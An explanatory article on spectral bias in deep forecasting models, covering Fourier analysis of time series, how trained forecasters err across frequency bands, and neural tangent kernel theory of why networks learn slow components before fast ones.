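# Spectral bias in deep forecasting models

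## What frequency means in a time series and in a forecast

Spectral bias, also called frequency bias or the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit slow variation earlier or better than fast variation. A network that predicts next week's electricity demand will usually get the trend and the daily rise and fall about right, but make short cycles, jumps and spikes too weak or miss them entirely. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses the term in its strict sense, which is that networks learn low-frequency components first during training. Work on forecasting often also uses the term to describe a finished forecast that is too smooth, which can happen for several reasons.

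"Slow" and "fast" have exact meanings here, taken from Fourier analysis, and these do not always match what looks slow or fast on a plot.

### The forecasting task

A time series is a list of numbers in time order, such as the hourly load on a power grid. A forecaster takes the last L values, called the lookback window, and predicts the next H values, where H is the horizon. *Future-distilled Spectral Enhancement for Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (Bai, Morioka and Kawahara, 2026) uses common settings, with a lookback of 96 steps and horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720. With hourly data, that means four days of history and a forecast of four to thirty days.

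Training runs the model on many past windows whose continuation is already in the data. Its error is usually measured as the mean squared error, the average of (forecast − truth)² over the horizon. Gradient descent finds the direction in which to change each of the model's weights to lower that error, then moves all the weights a small step that way. One pass through the training data is an epoch. A network that trains for too long starts to fit accidents of its training set, so practitioners hold some data back for validation and stop once the error there no longer falls, which is called early stopping. Bai and colleagues set its limit at three epochs. Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025) report in *FreIE* that several well-known forecasters trained for an average of only eight epochs on ETTh1, an hourly benchmark of loads and oil temperature at electricity transformers.

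The models fall into a few families.

- A linear model computes each future value as a weighted sum of past values.
- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) stacks several such layers with a nonlinear function between them.
- A recurrent network, such as the LSTM, goes through the window one step at a time and carries a running summary forward.
- A Transformer turns the window into tokens, often patches of consecutive time steps, and mixes information among them by attention, a weighting that depends on the tokens themselves.
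- A time series foundation model is a forecaster that its developers pretrain on many series and then apply to new ones without retraining.

DLinear, the standard example of the linear family, splits the window into a trend and a seasonal part and applies a single linear layer to each. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that this can match or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks. Foundation models differ from the other families mainly in their training data. Most are Transformers, though *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) also covers recurrent and MLP-based ones.

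### The Fourier transform and the power spectrum

Suppose the load on a small grid averages 100 megawatts (MW). It swings 20 MW above and below that average once every 24 hours, and a 2 MW ripple on top of the swing repeats every 3 hours. A 96-hour window then holds four cycles of the daily swing and 32 of the ripple. On a plot, the ripple looks like a slight unevenness on a large wave.

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) recovers these facts from the 96 raw numbers. For a window of N values x(0), …, x(N−1), it computes

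X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), with the sum over n from 0 to N−1.

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine that complete k cycles in the window. The formula multiplies the series by that wave, point by point, and adds up the products. The products reinforce one another if the series contains a rhythm of k cycles and cancel otherwise. The sum, X(k), is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the component (the wave's amplitude is 2|X(k)|/N), and its angle gives the phase, or where the peaks fall in the window. In the example, the DFT returns amplitudes of 20 at k = 4 and 2 at k = 32, the average at k = 0, and zero everywhere else.

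The energy of a component is its squared amplitude, and a plot of energy against frequency is the power spectrum. Squaring widens the gap between strong and weak components, so the daily swing has ten times the amplitude of the ripple but a hundred times its energy (400 against 4). By Parseval's theorem, the mean squared value of a series is the sum of the contributions from its frequencies, and a wave of amplitude A contributes A²/2. A forecast's errors also form a series, so the mean squared error splits exactly into a share for each frequency.

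The sampling interval and window length limit the frequencies a spectrum can contain. Hourly data cannot show cycles shorter than two hours, which is k = 48 in the example. A week is 168 hours, so a 96-hour window holds less than one weekly cycle, and the difference between weekdays and weekends appears only as a drift or a bend. A cycle that does not fit a whole number of times into the window also leaks into neighbouring frequencies. To avoid this, Yucekaya, Bilge and Yukseltan (2025), in *Segregation of hourly electricity consumption*, cut their load data to whole numbers of weeks.

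### Trend, season, jump and spike

Real electricity demand has a spectrum much like the invented one, but with more lines. *Spectral Analysis of Electricity Demand Using Hilbert–Huang Transform* (Luque, Anguita and colleagues, 2020) computed the spectrum of 29,183 hourly values for Spain, about 40 months. The two main peaks were at once a day and twice a day, because Spanish demand falls at night and has two high points during the day. The next peak was at once a week, and a closer look at the low frequencies showed another at twice a year, from winter heating and summer cooling.

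The twice-a-day peak is a harmonic. A season rarely has the shape of a pure sine wave, so the DFT represents it by adding harmonics, which are waves at two, three, four and more times the basic frequency. The harmonics of the daily cycle have periods of 12, 8, 6 hours and so on, and the eighth has a period of 3 hours. Yucekaya and colleagues describe the daily load curve as rising sharply in the morning and falling more slowly in the evening, and the DFT needs high harmonics to represent a steep rise. A 3-hour component in load data can therefore come from the shape of an ordinary day rather than from anything that happens every three hours.

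A trend's energy lies mostly at the low end of the spectrum, but some of it appears at high frequencies because the DFT treats the window as one period of an endlessly repeating series. If the load climbs steadily by 10 MW over the four days, the repeated series drops by 10 MW in a single step where one window ends and the next begins. Wong (2019), in *MATH 356 Lecture Notes: Fourier Series, Convergence in L²*, shows that the amplitudes of such a sawtooth fall only as 1/k. Leaving the average aside, about 61% of the climb's energy is at k = 1 and 87% is in the first four frequencies, with the rest spread thinly across all the higher ones. If an analyst does not remove the trend first, some of the high-frequency energy in the spectrum will come from this slow climb.

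A jump has the same kind of tail for a more direct reason. The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing's *Fourier Transform Pairs* gives the exact spectrum of a block of height 1 that lasts M steps in a window of N:

|X(k)| = |sin(πkM/N) / sin(πk/N)|.

For slow components, the denominator is close to πk/N, so the amplitude falls roughly as 1/k. If the load rises by 10 MW halfway through the 96 hours and stays up, the amplitude is 6.4 MW at k = 1, 2.1 MW at k = 3, and about 0.25 MW near the 3-hour period. Slow components make up most of the jump, and only its edge depends on the fast ones. For a corner, where the slope changes suddenly but the level does not, the amplitude falls faster, as 1/k². In general, smoother functions have coefficients that fall faster (Wong).

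When M = 1, the block is a single spike. The numerator and denominator are equal, so the formula gives 1 at every frequency. The spike therefore spreads evenly over the whole spectrum, and moving it within the window changes only the phases. If the load rises by 96 MW for one hour, the event contributes an amplitude of 2 MW at practically every frequency in the window, which is small enough to miss easily. Yucekaya and colleagues could see Turkish religious holidays and Italian summer shutdowns plainly in plots of the load over time, but they describe disturbances this short as quite hard to detect in spectral analysis.

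These spectra also show what a forecast looks like when its fast components are missing. If only the average and the four slowest frequencies of the example are kept, the 3-hour ripple vanishes. The 96 MW spike becomes a hump 9 MW high and about 21 hours wide. The jump is preserved best, though it becomes a slope, with ripples on either side that overshoot the true level by roughly 9% of the jump's height.

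### Fast and abrupt

The ripple and the spike both have a 2 MW component at k = 32, but they differ in predictability. The ripple is fast but completely regular, so a forecaster can continue it from the 32 repetitions in the lookback window. The spike is abrupt, and if nothing in the past data indicates that it is coming, no forecaster can predict when it will occur, however well the forecaster models high frequencies.

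Bai and colleagues have a small theorem that makes the distinction precise. Take one band of frequencies, and let Δ be the gap there between the true future and some existing forecast. Let m be the average of Δ over all the futures compatible with what is known at forecast time. Then for any correction h that uses only this knowledge,

E|Δ − h|² = E|Δ − m|² + E|m − h|²,

where E stands for the expected value. The second term disappears if the correction is ideal. The first does not contain h at all, so no correction can reduce it. (If the existing forecast is simply zero, the same identity applies to forecasts themselves.)

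For the steady ripple, the first term is zero and all the error at k = 32 is avoidable. If a 96 MW spike is certain to come within the next 96 hours but is equally likely in each of them, the average over the possibilities is a flat 1 MW in every hour. A flat line has no energy above k = 0, so everything the spike adds at k = 32, or at any other frequency above zero, falls into the unavoidable term. An analyst cannot tell from a power spectrum of the true future which of the two cases applies.

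Some abrupt events are predictable, however, if the model has the right inputs. Turkey's religious holidays follow the lunar calendar and fall about ten days earlier each year. A model that receives only four days of past load has little information for predicting the drop in load on a holiday, but adding the calendar as an input provides the date in advance. Missing high-frequency energy is therefore a fault in a forecast only to the extent that the inputs made it predictable.

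### Absolute and relative band error

A band error is a forecast error within a range of frequencies. The absolute version takes the difference between the forecast's DFT and the true one. The relative version divides that difference by the true amplitude, as Δ(k) = |forecast X(k) − true X(k)| / |true X(k)|, which is the measure that Piao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fredformer*, use. The choice between them can reverse the verdict on a model. Here is a forecast of the example load that makes the daily swing a little too small and leaves out the ripple:

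| Component | True amplitude | Forecast amplitude | Absolute error | Relative error | Contribution to mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour swing | 20 MW | 18 MW | 2 MW | 10% | 2 MW² |
| 3-hour ripple | 2 MW | 0 MW | 2 MW | 100% | 2 MW² |

The forecast has the same absolute error on the swing and the ripple, but relative to the size of each, it is good on the swing and fails completely on the ripple. This failure barely affects the overall score because the ripple accounts for only 2 MW² of the load's 202 MW² variance.

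Errors in timing count as well as errors in size, because X(k) includes the phase. If a forecast reproduces both waves at full strength but one hour late, the relative error on the daily swing is 26%, because an hour is 1/24 of its cycle. The relative error on the ripple is 173%, because an hour is a third of its cycle. Leaving the ripple out would give an error of 100%.

Absolute and relative errors can each mislead when read alone. Absolute errors depend on the scale of the data. For DLinear at a 96-step horizon, Bai and colleagues report a high-frequency squared error of 2.26 on ETTh1 and 198.69 on Traffic, a set of road-occupancy records. Traffic may just have more high-frequency energy, so the gap doesn't show that DLinear is nearly ninety times worse at forecasting it. Relative errors exaggerate small misses where the true amplitude is close to zero, turning them into errors of several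 hundred per cent. Piao and colleagues avoid this by looking only at "key" components, which are the strongest in their part of the spectrum in both the history and the true future.

The meaning of "high" also varies between studies, because they divide the frequency bands differently. Sun and colleagues call the lowest 10% of frequencies low, the next 40% middle and the upper half high. In a 96-hour window of hourly data, this puts the daily cycle just inside the low band, its 12-hour harmonic in the middle band, and everything with a period under four hours in the high band. Bai and colleagues instead set the boundary separately for each dataset, at the frequency where the running total of energy stops rising steeply.

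### The puzzle

The 3-hour ripple is regular and appears many times in the lookback window, yet trained forecasters often weaken or drop components like it. This is harder to explain than missing an unannounced spike, which nobody could have forecast. Piao and colleagues show an electricity series on which a forecast follows the slow components well but neglects faster ones that were present in the history and continued into the future.

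Researchers have offered four explanations for why forecasting models capture slow components better than fast ones. Gradient descent may reduce error on slow components first, so that training ends before the model has learned the fast ones. The data may also cause the imbalance, since slow components usually carry most of the energy and so dominate what the model learns. The architecture may contribute too, because attention and patching can act as low-pass filters, which keep slow components and weaken fast ones. Finally, the squared-error loss may be enough by itself, since the forecast that minimises it is the average of all the futures compatible with the past, and this average is usually smoother than any single future.

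## How trained forecasters err at slow and fast frequencies

In *FreIE*, Sun and colleagues measured ten trained forecasters' errors in each frequency band as groundwork for their own method, which they spell FreLE. They used ETTh2, an hourly electricity transformer dataset like ETTh1, and each forecaster predicted the next 96 hours from the previous 96. As before, the low band is the lowest 10% of frequencies, the middle band is the next 40%, and the high band is the upper half.

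### Ten forecasters on one dataset

The band columns below give the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE). The last column gives the MSE of the forecast. The table lists the models from most to least accurate.

| Model | Type | Low | Middle | High | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITS | Linear, on low-pass filtered Fourier coefficients | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.27 |
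| TiDE | MLP | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| FreDF | Trained with a loss on Fourier coefficients | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| TimesNet | Folds the series into two-dimensional grids by period | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| DLinear | Linear | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| FEDformer | Transformer with attention across frequencies | 0.47 | 1.39 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| FreTS | MLP on Fourier coefficients | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.51 | 0.35 |
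| Autoformer | Transformer that separates trend and season | 0.26 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Crossformer | Transformer | 0.55 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.70 |
| Transformer | The original design | 1.80 | 2.32 | 2.95 | 2.08 |

Nine of the ten models have their largest error in the high band. The pattern appears in linear models, MLPs and Transformers, and in models that work directly on Fourier coefficients as well as those that do not.

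In Sun and colleagues' table, the error rises strictly from the low to the middle to the high band in eight models. They make the stronger claim that this holds for every model except TimesNet, but FreTS is also an exception, with an error of 0.80 in the low band and only 0.23 in the middle band. In two of the eight, TiDE and FEDformer, the middle and high errors differ by less than 5%. The table gives one figure per model, with no spread over repeated runs, so gaps that small could be due to chance.

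Lower high-band error does not go with lower MSE here. FITS has the lowest MSE of all the models, although its high-band error is 22 times that of TimesNet. TimesNet fits the high band almost perfectly, but its MSE is 18% higher than that of FITS. The ranking of these two is probably sound, because *FilterNet* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2024) lists MSEs of 0.295 for FITS and 0.340 for TimesNet in the same setting. FITS fits the high band poorly by design, because it low-pass filters its input. Fast components with little energy, such as the 3-hour ripple in the invented load series, add little to the MSE, so a model can discard them and still rank first.

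### Can the bands be compared?

The claim about ordering relies on comparing errors across a row of the table, which is valid only if all three bands use the same scale. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they scaled the errors, and their figures suggest that the scales differ.

TimesNet's reported global RMSE over all frequencies is 0.25, but its RMSE is 0.67 in the middle band, which contains 40% of the frequencies. Even if its forecasts were perfect at every other frequency, its global RMSE would be √0.4 × 0.67, or 0.42. The global errors are also hard to reconcile with the MSEs. By Parseval's theorem, the two measures would rank the models in the same order if the errors were on a common scale, yet TimesNet has by far the lowest global error and only the fourth-lowest MSE.

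The errors may be relative, with each band's error divided by its true strength. If so, a forecast that leaves out a component completely would have an error of 1, and one that only makes the component too weak would have an error below 1. Eight of the ten models have errors above 1 in the high band, so their forecasts would have to contain plenty of fast variation at the wrong strength or in the wrong place, rather than being too smooth.

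Comparisons down a column are safer, because every model is tested on the same data and presumably with the same scaling. Even there, the TimesNet figure of 0.05 needs confirmation. Bai and colleagues trained TimesNet on ETTh1 and describe its forecasts as the most over-smoothed of the six forecasters they tested, though their supporting spectrum covers only TimesNet. The two datasets are so alike that it is hard to see why the same model would fit fast variation almost perfectly on one and smooth it away on the other.

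### Other measurements of finished forecasters

Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*. They built artificial signals from one slow wave and one fast wave, varied both frequencies, and measured the forecast error at each wave's frequency separately. They tested two versions of Chronos-Bolt, a foundation model from Amazon. One reads the history in patches of 16 time steps, and the other reads it one step at a time. The 16-step version followed the slow wave but failed badly on the fast one, which the one-step version forecast much better. Yu and colleagues report that most foundation models with large patches are also biased toward slow components.

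Both waves repeat regularly in the history, so this is the same puzzle as the 3-hour ripple, but under controlled conditions. The one-step version handles the same signals better, so not all models in this family share the error.

Yi and colleagues studied the filter inside their own model, FilterNet. The model takes the DFT of the lookback window, X(k), and multiplies each component by a learned weight H(k). The size of H(k) is the filter's gain, the factor by which it strengthens or weakens that component. FilterNet then transforms the result back into a series and passes it to an ordinary feed-forward network, which produces the forecast. On ETTh1 and a set of weather records, the learned filters used the whole spectrum. By contrast, they report that two Transformers preserve slow components and weaken fast ones. These are PatchTST, which cuts the window into patches, and iTransformer,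 which turns each whole series into a single token.

This kind of contrast is weaker evidence of the bias than it looks, though researchers often cite it. The plotting procedure in *FilterNet* starts from an explicit filter. PatchTST and iTransformer contain no such filter, and Yi and colleagues do not describe how they obtained a response for those two models. A gain is also different from a forecast error. Even in FilterNet, the feed-forward network after the filter can strengthen or weaken components again.

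In a small forecasting test on a signal made of a slow, a medium and a fast wave, iTransformer had an MSE of 0.11 and FilterNet had one of 0.000027, about 4,000 times smaller. The signal contained nothing else, so practically all of iTransformer's error was avoidable. However, a single MSE cannot show which of the three waves iTransformer got wrong.

The Traffic results in *FilterNet* resemble those for FITS. On this road-occupancy dataset, iTransformer beats both versions of FilterNet at a 96-step horizon, with an MSE of 0.395 against 0.430 and 0.506. One reason Yi and colleagues offer is that the data's main patterns lie at low frequencies. Another is that Traffic has 862 related series, which suits iTransformer because its attention works across series.

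*RouteTS* (2026) compares the spectrum of forecasts from FBM, a model that works in the frequency domain, with that of the true future. The true series has energy at many frequencies, including medium and fast ones, but almost all the forecast's energy is in a few slow components. However, the example combines regular cycles with brief local events, which may be unpredictable. The comparison therefore shows that the forecasts are smooth, but not how much of the missing energy a better model could have predicted.

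Bai and colleagues measured DLinear's squared error in the high-frequency band at four horizons. On ETTh1 it rose from 2.26 at 96 steps to 3.83 at 720. Part of this growth may come from how the measure depends on forecast length, rather than from fast components becoming harder to forecast further ahead. The error grew by almost exactly the same proportions on all four of their datasets: 18 to 19% by 192 steps, 38 to 39% by 336, and about 70% by 720. Forecasts of electricity use and road traffic are unlikely to worsen at such similar rates. Bai and colleagues also give no matching figures for the low band, so we can't tell from these results whether DLinear is worse at fast components than at slow ones.

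Some papers assert the bias without measuring it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) state in *FreqCycle* that linear layers and MLPs are inherently poor at representing medium and fast components. Their supporting plot shows only that those components have little energy in the Traffic data, which would be true whatever model they used.

*Benchmarking M-LTSF* (Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn, 2025) found a clear exception to the general pattern. On artificial series without noise, four forecasters did worst on the slowest cycles, some of which were too long to fit into the lookback window, and there were no significant differences among the faster bands.

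### Learned late, or wrong at the end

All of these measurements describe forecasters after training, whereas spectral bias in its strict sense concerns the order of learning. Errors after training don't always reflect that order. A network may learn a fast component late but completely, so that the delay doesn't affect the finished forecast. A component may also stay weak however long training lasts, because the architecture filters it out. Late learning causes a permanent error only if training stops too soon, which is a real possibility when forecasters train for about eight epochs.

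Sun and colleagues define spectral bias by the order in which a model learns frequencies, but they present a table of errors by frequency band as confirmation that virtually all models have it. Each entry is a single value for a trained model, so the table doesn't show the order of learning. Their evidence for that order comes from separate experiments on sums of sine waves.

In one of these, a two-layer network learned the curve

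y = sin x + 2 sin 2x + 3 sin 3x.

Sun and colleagues recorded the error at each of the three frequencies during training. The slow wave converged quickly and the fast one slowly, as earlier work on such networks had found. The fast wave converged last even though it had three times the amplitude of the slow one, and so nine times the energy.

This experiment shows late learning, but not in forecasting. The network takes a position x and returns the height of the curve there. If x stands for time, the network's only input is the time, with no past values of the series. Most theorems about spectral bias concern this setting. They deal with input-space frequency, which is how fast the output oscillates as the input changes. When time is the only input, this is the same as temporal frequency, which is how fast the series oscillates in time.

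A forecaster's inputs are past values, so the function it has to learn can be smooth even when the series oscillates quickly. To continue a steady 3-hour ripple, for example, a model only has to copy the value from three hours earlier. Its output is then a linear function of one input, which is about as smooth as a function can be. A network that is slow to learn a wiggly curve may therefore have no trouble with this kind of rule.

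Sun and colleagues again found a strong bias when they replaced the two-layer network with an LSTM. They tried two activation functions, the nonlinear functions a network applies between its weighted sums: ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and tanh, which squeezes values into the range −1 to 1. They do not state what the LSTM's input was, but they present the runs as the earlier experiment with a different network, which suggests that the input was still x and the task still curve fitting. The runs would be more relevant to forecasting if the LSTM had predicted the next values of y from past ones.

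### A failed cure

The choice of activation function matters because, in the theory of wide two-layer networks, it determines how quickly the error at each frequency shrinks. Earlier work on these networks had suggested that the bias would weaken if the activation function rose and fell instead of only rising. Sun and colleagues tested this in the LSTM with the Ricker function, which is proportional to

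(1 − (x/a)²) · exp(−x²/2a²).

The function's graph is a central bump with a shallow dip on either side, and the parameter *a* sets the width. It was already known to work well in two-layer networks.

With a = 1, the function reduced the LSTM's bias in some runs, but a small change in the waves' coefficients was enough to make the mixture more difficult and the effect negligible. Sun and colleagues plot two targets, sin x + sin 2x + sin 3x and the earlier curve with coefficients 1, 2 and 3. The choice of a also strongly affected the network's training speed and final performance, so the function added a parameter that had to be tuned.

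They concluded that activation functions cannot be the whole cause, and changed the loss instead. The table of band errors supports this conclusion, as far as its scaling can be trusted, because DLinear and FITS contain no activation functions yet both have their largest errors in the high band. The failure of the Ricker function is narrower evidence, because it was tested only in one type of network on artificial curves, not in a forecaster trained on real data.

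### Following the errors through training

Piao and colleagues came closer to observing the order in which a forecasting model learns different frequencies. They generated a series of 10,000 time steps dominated by three regular waves and trained PatchTST, a Transformer, to forecast it. They recorded the relative error on each wave over 50 epochs, using the formula given earlier, so the scale of the errors is known.

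When the slow wave was the strongest, its relative error fell to about 0.01. The error on the fast wave was still almost 0.95 at the end of training, barely better than leaving the wave out. Training lasted about six times as long as the eight-epoch average that Sun and colleagues report for real forecasters. The experiment shows that the model learned the slow wave first, but not whether it would have learned the fast wave with more training.

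Piao and colleagues then made the fast wave the strongest and the slow wave the weakest. This reversed the order of the errors, so the model's relative error was lowest on the fast wave and highest on the slow one. In contrast, the two-layer network of Sun and colleagues learned the slow wave first even when the fast wave had nine times as much energy. The experiments used different networks and inputs, so they do not contradict each other outright, but only Sun and colleagues' curve-fitting result fits a rule that slow components are always learned first.

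## First explanation: gradient descent learns smooth functions first

The rule that networks learn slow components before fast ones comes from experiments on curve fitting. Two groups reported it independently. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) called it the frequency principle, but reported it only for functions that low frequencies already dominate.

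That restriction leaves open the possibility that the slow components are also the strongest, and that a network learns them first simply for that reason. Rahaman and colleagues designed their main experiment to test this.

### The original experiments

The target curve was a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units and trained on 200 evenly spaced points. Every 100 steps, Rahaman and colleagues took the DFT of the network's output and divided the amplitude at each of the ten frequencies by the true amplitude. A ratio of 1 meant the network had reproduced that wave at full amplitude.

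When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network learned the full amplitude of the slowest ones first. The order stayed the same in a second version, where the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, giving the fastest wave 100 times the energy of the slowest. Sun and colleagues' two-layer network behaved the same way with three waves, but this test covers ten frequencies and averages over ten sets of random phases.

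Rahaman and colleagues then looked for the effect in real data, images of handwritten digits. They added a wave to the correct answers as noise and measured the network's error against the clean answers. When the noise was slow, the network learned it early, which raised even its lowest error. When the noise was fast, the error fell while the network learned the true answers, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. Early stopping at the lowest error would have removed almost all the fast noise, but it would remove a fast signal just as effectively, which is a problem in forecasting.

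Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, extended the tests to photographs and to larger image classifiers such as VGG16. A full Fourier transform over hundreds of pixel values is impractical, so they used a blur. They averaged the correct answers over images with similar pixel values to get the low-frequency part, and took the remainder as the high-frequency part. They split the network's answers the same way. The relative error fell much faster on the low-frequency part than on the high-frequency part for every network they tried, including those trained with a classification loss rather than squared error.

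### Corners, slopes and fragile weights

One explanation starts from the shape of the functions that a ReLU network can produce. Each unit is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. With a single input, the network's output is therefore a chain of straight segments joined at corners, and the spectrum of a corner falls as 1/k², where k is frequency. Rahaman and colleagues generalized this to networks with d inputs, proving that the spectrum falls as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction of the input space. It falls as slowly as 1/k² only in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between the function's linear pieces.

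These rates allow fast components if the pieces are numerous and steep enough. But the size of the weights limits how steep the pieces can be, and gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually. Rahaman and colleagues measured the weights during training and found that they grew as the network fitted faster waves.

A further experiment concerned what happens after training. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on waves of 10 to 50 cycles, all of equal amplitude. They then moved all its weights a fixed distance in a random direction, and averaged the effect over 100 such directions. The slow waves survived much larger moves than the fast ones. In their interpretation, a fast wave needs many weights in precise agreement, so the settings that produce it occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights. (This is robustness to changed weights, a different matter from robustness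 to changed inputs.)

Xu and colleagues gave a separate argument that applies to networks with smooth activation functions. They considered a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and two frequencies that it had not yet learned. When the weights are small, the error at the lower frequency usually contributes more to the gradient of every weight than the error at the higher one. The share of weight settings that are exceptions shrinks exponentially as the weights get smaller. This happens because tanh is smooth and the spectrum of its derivative falls exponentially. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extended this kind of argument to deeper networks. By the same reasoning, ReLU networks should have a milder bias, because their corners contain more high-frequency energy. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes ReLU networks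 in this way.

### The kernel argument

None of this gives a learning time for each frequency. The theory that does so follows the errors rather than the weights.

Suppose a network produces the output f(x) for an input x. It has n training examples, and its error on example i is e_i = f(x_i) − y_i, where y_i is the correct value. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

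−η Σ_j e_j g_j,

where η is the step size and g_j is the gradient of f(x_j), a list of how strongly each weight affects the output on example j.

The same weights serve all the examples, so a correction for one of them also changes the output on the others. For a small step, the change in the error on example i is

−η Σ_j K_ij e_j, with K_ij = g_i · g_j.

The matrix K is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), after the paper *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Its entry K_ij is large when the outputs on examples i and j depend on the weights in similar ways, as they usually do when the inputs are close together.

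The gradients change as the weights move, so K normally changes during training. The theory assumes K stays fixed, which amounts to treating the output as a linear function of the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that this approximation becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide, a result that *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarises. Roughly, a very wide network can fit the data while each weight moves only slightly.

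With K fixed, every step multiplies the list of errors by the same matrix, I − ηK, where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the training examples that a step shrinks without changing their shape. Any initial error is a sum of these patterns, and each one then shrinks independently of the rest. If a pattern has eigenvalue λ and initial size a(0), its size after t steps is

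a(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t a(0) ≈ exp(−ηλt) a(0).

If we measure time in units of 1/η steps, this is exp(−λt). A pattern shrinks to 5% of its initial size in about 3/λ, so a pattern with half the eigenvalue takes twice as long.

This time does not depend on the starting size a(0). A component ten times as strong begins with ten times the error but loses the same fraction of it at each step. The theory therefore explains the second version of Rahaman and colleagues' experiment, in which giving the fast waves extra energy did not help the network learn them.

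Frequency enters the derivation only through the shape of the eigenvectors. Suppose the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, and K_ij depends only on the distance between inputs i and j. The eigenvectors of K are then sine and cosine waves, and each eigenvalue is the strength of that wave's frequency in the kernel. Correcting the error at one input also changes the predictions at its neighbours. If the error is a slow wave, the neighbours have errors of the same sign, so the correction reduces their errors too. If it is a fast wave, some neighbours have errors of the opposite sign, and the corrections largely cancel.

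A different matrix can change the order in which errors shrink. The Jacobi method, a classical way of solving equations by repeated correction, also multiplies the error by a fixed matrix at each step. Xu and colleagues showed that, on a standard equation from physics, the Jacobi method removed high-frequency errors first, whereas a neural network trained on the same problem removed low-frequency errors first.

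### Learning times on the circle

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues for inputs spread uniformly around a circle. Their network has two layers of ReLU units, with an offset (a constant) added to each unit's weighted sum. A wave that completes k cycles around the circle has the eigenvalue

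- 1/π² + 1/8 for k = 1,
- (k² + 1) / (π²(k² − 1)²) for even k,
- 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards.

For large k both of the last two formulas approach 1/(π²k²), so the learning time grows as the square of the frequency. At low frequencies the exact eigenvalues give a wider gap than the bare square:

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to frequency 1 | Frequency squared |
|---|---|---|---|
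| 1 | 0.226 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 56 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.000255 | 887 | 400 |

The difference comes from the extra 1/8 in the first eigenvalue, which speeds up learning at frequency 1 but not at higher frequencies. The learning time grows by a factor of 16 from frequency 5 to frequency 20, as the square law predicts. When a network has removed 95% of its error at frequency 1, about 95% of the error at frequency 5 and 99.7% of the error at frequency 20 remain.

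Basri and colleagues compared the prediction with real training runs. They trained networks on one frequency at a time and counted the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. The time grew as k^1.94 for both a two-layer network with 4,000 units and a network with five hidden layers. The exponent was 2.11 for a ten-layer network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The lowest frequencies took slightly longer than predicted because they depended more on the initial weights, so the factor of 56 in the table may be a little too large in practice.

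They also trained a network on a sum of two waves, of frequencies 4 and 14. It matched the slow wave after 50 epochs and the whole curve only after about 22,000. The whole curve therefore took about 440 times as long, far more than the factor of roughly 15 that the eigenvalues give when both fits must reach the same accuracy. The second fit may have had to meet a stricter standard, so the example illustrates the order of learning better than its speed.

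The number of inputs also matters. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, where each input has two degrees of freedom instead of one, the measured times grew roughly as k³ in two cases and somewhat more slowly in a third. In numerical calculations for higher dimensions, the exponent continued to rise by about one for each additional degree of freedom.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorem behind these learning times applies only to extremely wide networks, because the number of units it requires grows at least as the seventh power of the number of training examples. Basri and colleagues used 1,001 examples, and 1,001 to the seventh power is about 10²¹, but their networks in the circle experiments had at most 4,000 units. Their results still agreed closely with the prediction, which shows that it can hold far outside the conditions of the proof, at least for small networks on simple targets.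 Basri and colleagues left open whether it also holds for large practical systems.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that a two-layer network can learn the components with large eigenvalues even when it is too narrow to fit the training data completely. In their bound, both the width and the number of examples needed grow as the eigenvalues get smaller. Where small eigenvalues belong to fast components, learning those components takes more training, more units and more data.

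Finite networks can also fail in ways that a fixed kernel does not show. Wang, Zhou and Meng (2026), in *RepNN*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 400 units on a sine wave with 15 cycles between −1 and 1. The network could form about 400 corners, which should be plenty, but it matched the curve only in a narrow region around zero. A common way to initialize the weights sets all the offsets to zero, which puts every corner at zero, and most corners were still close to zero after training. When Wang and colleagues spread the corners over the whole interval and made the initial slopes steeper, a network of the same size captured the wave. These changes greatly reduced the delay for fast components, but low frequencies still converged first.

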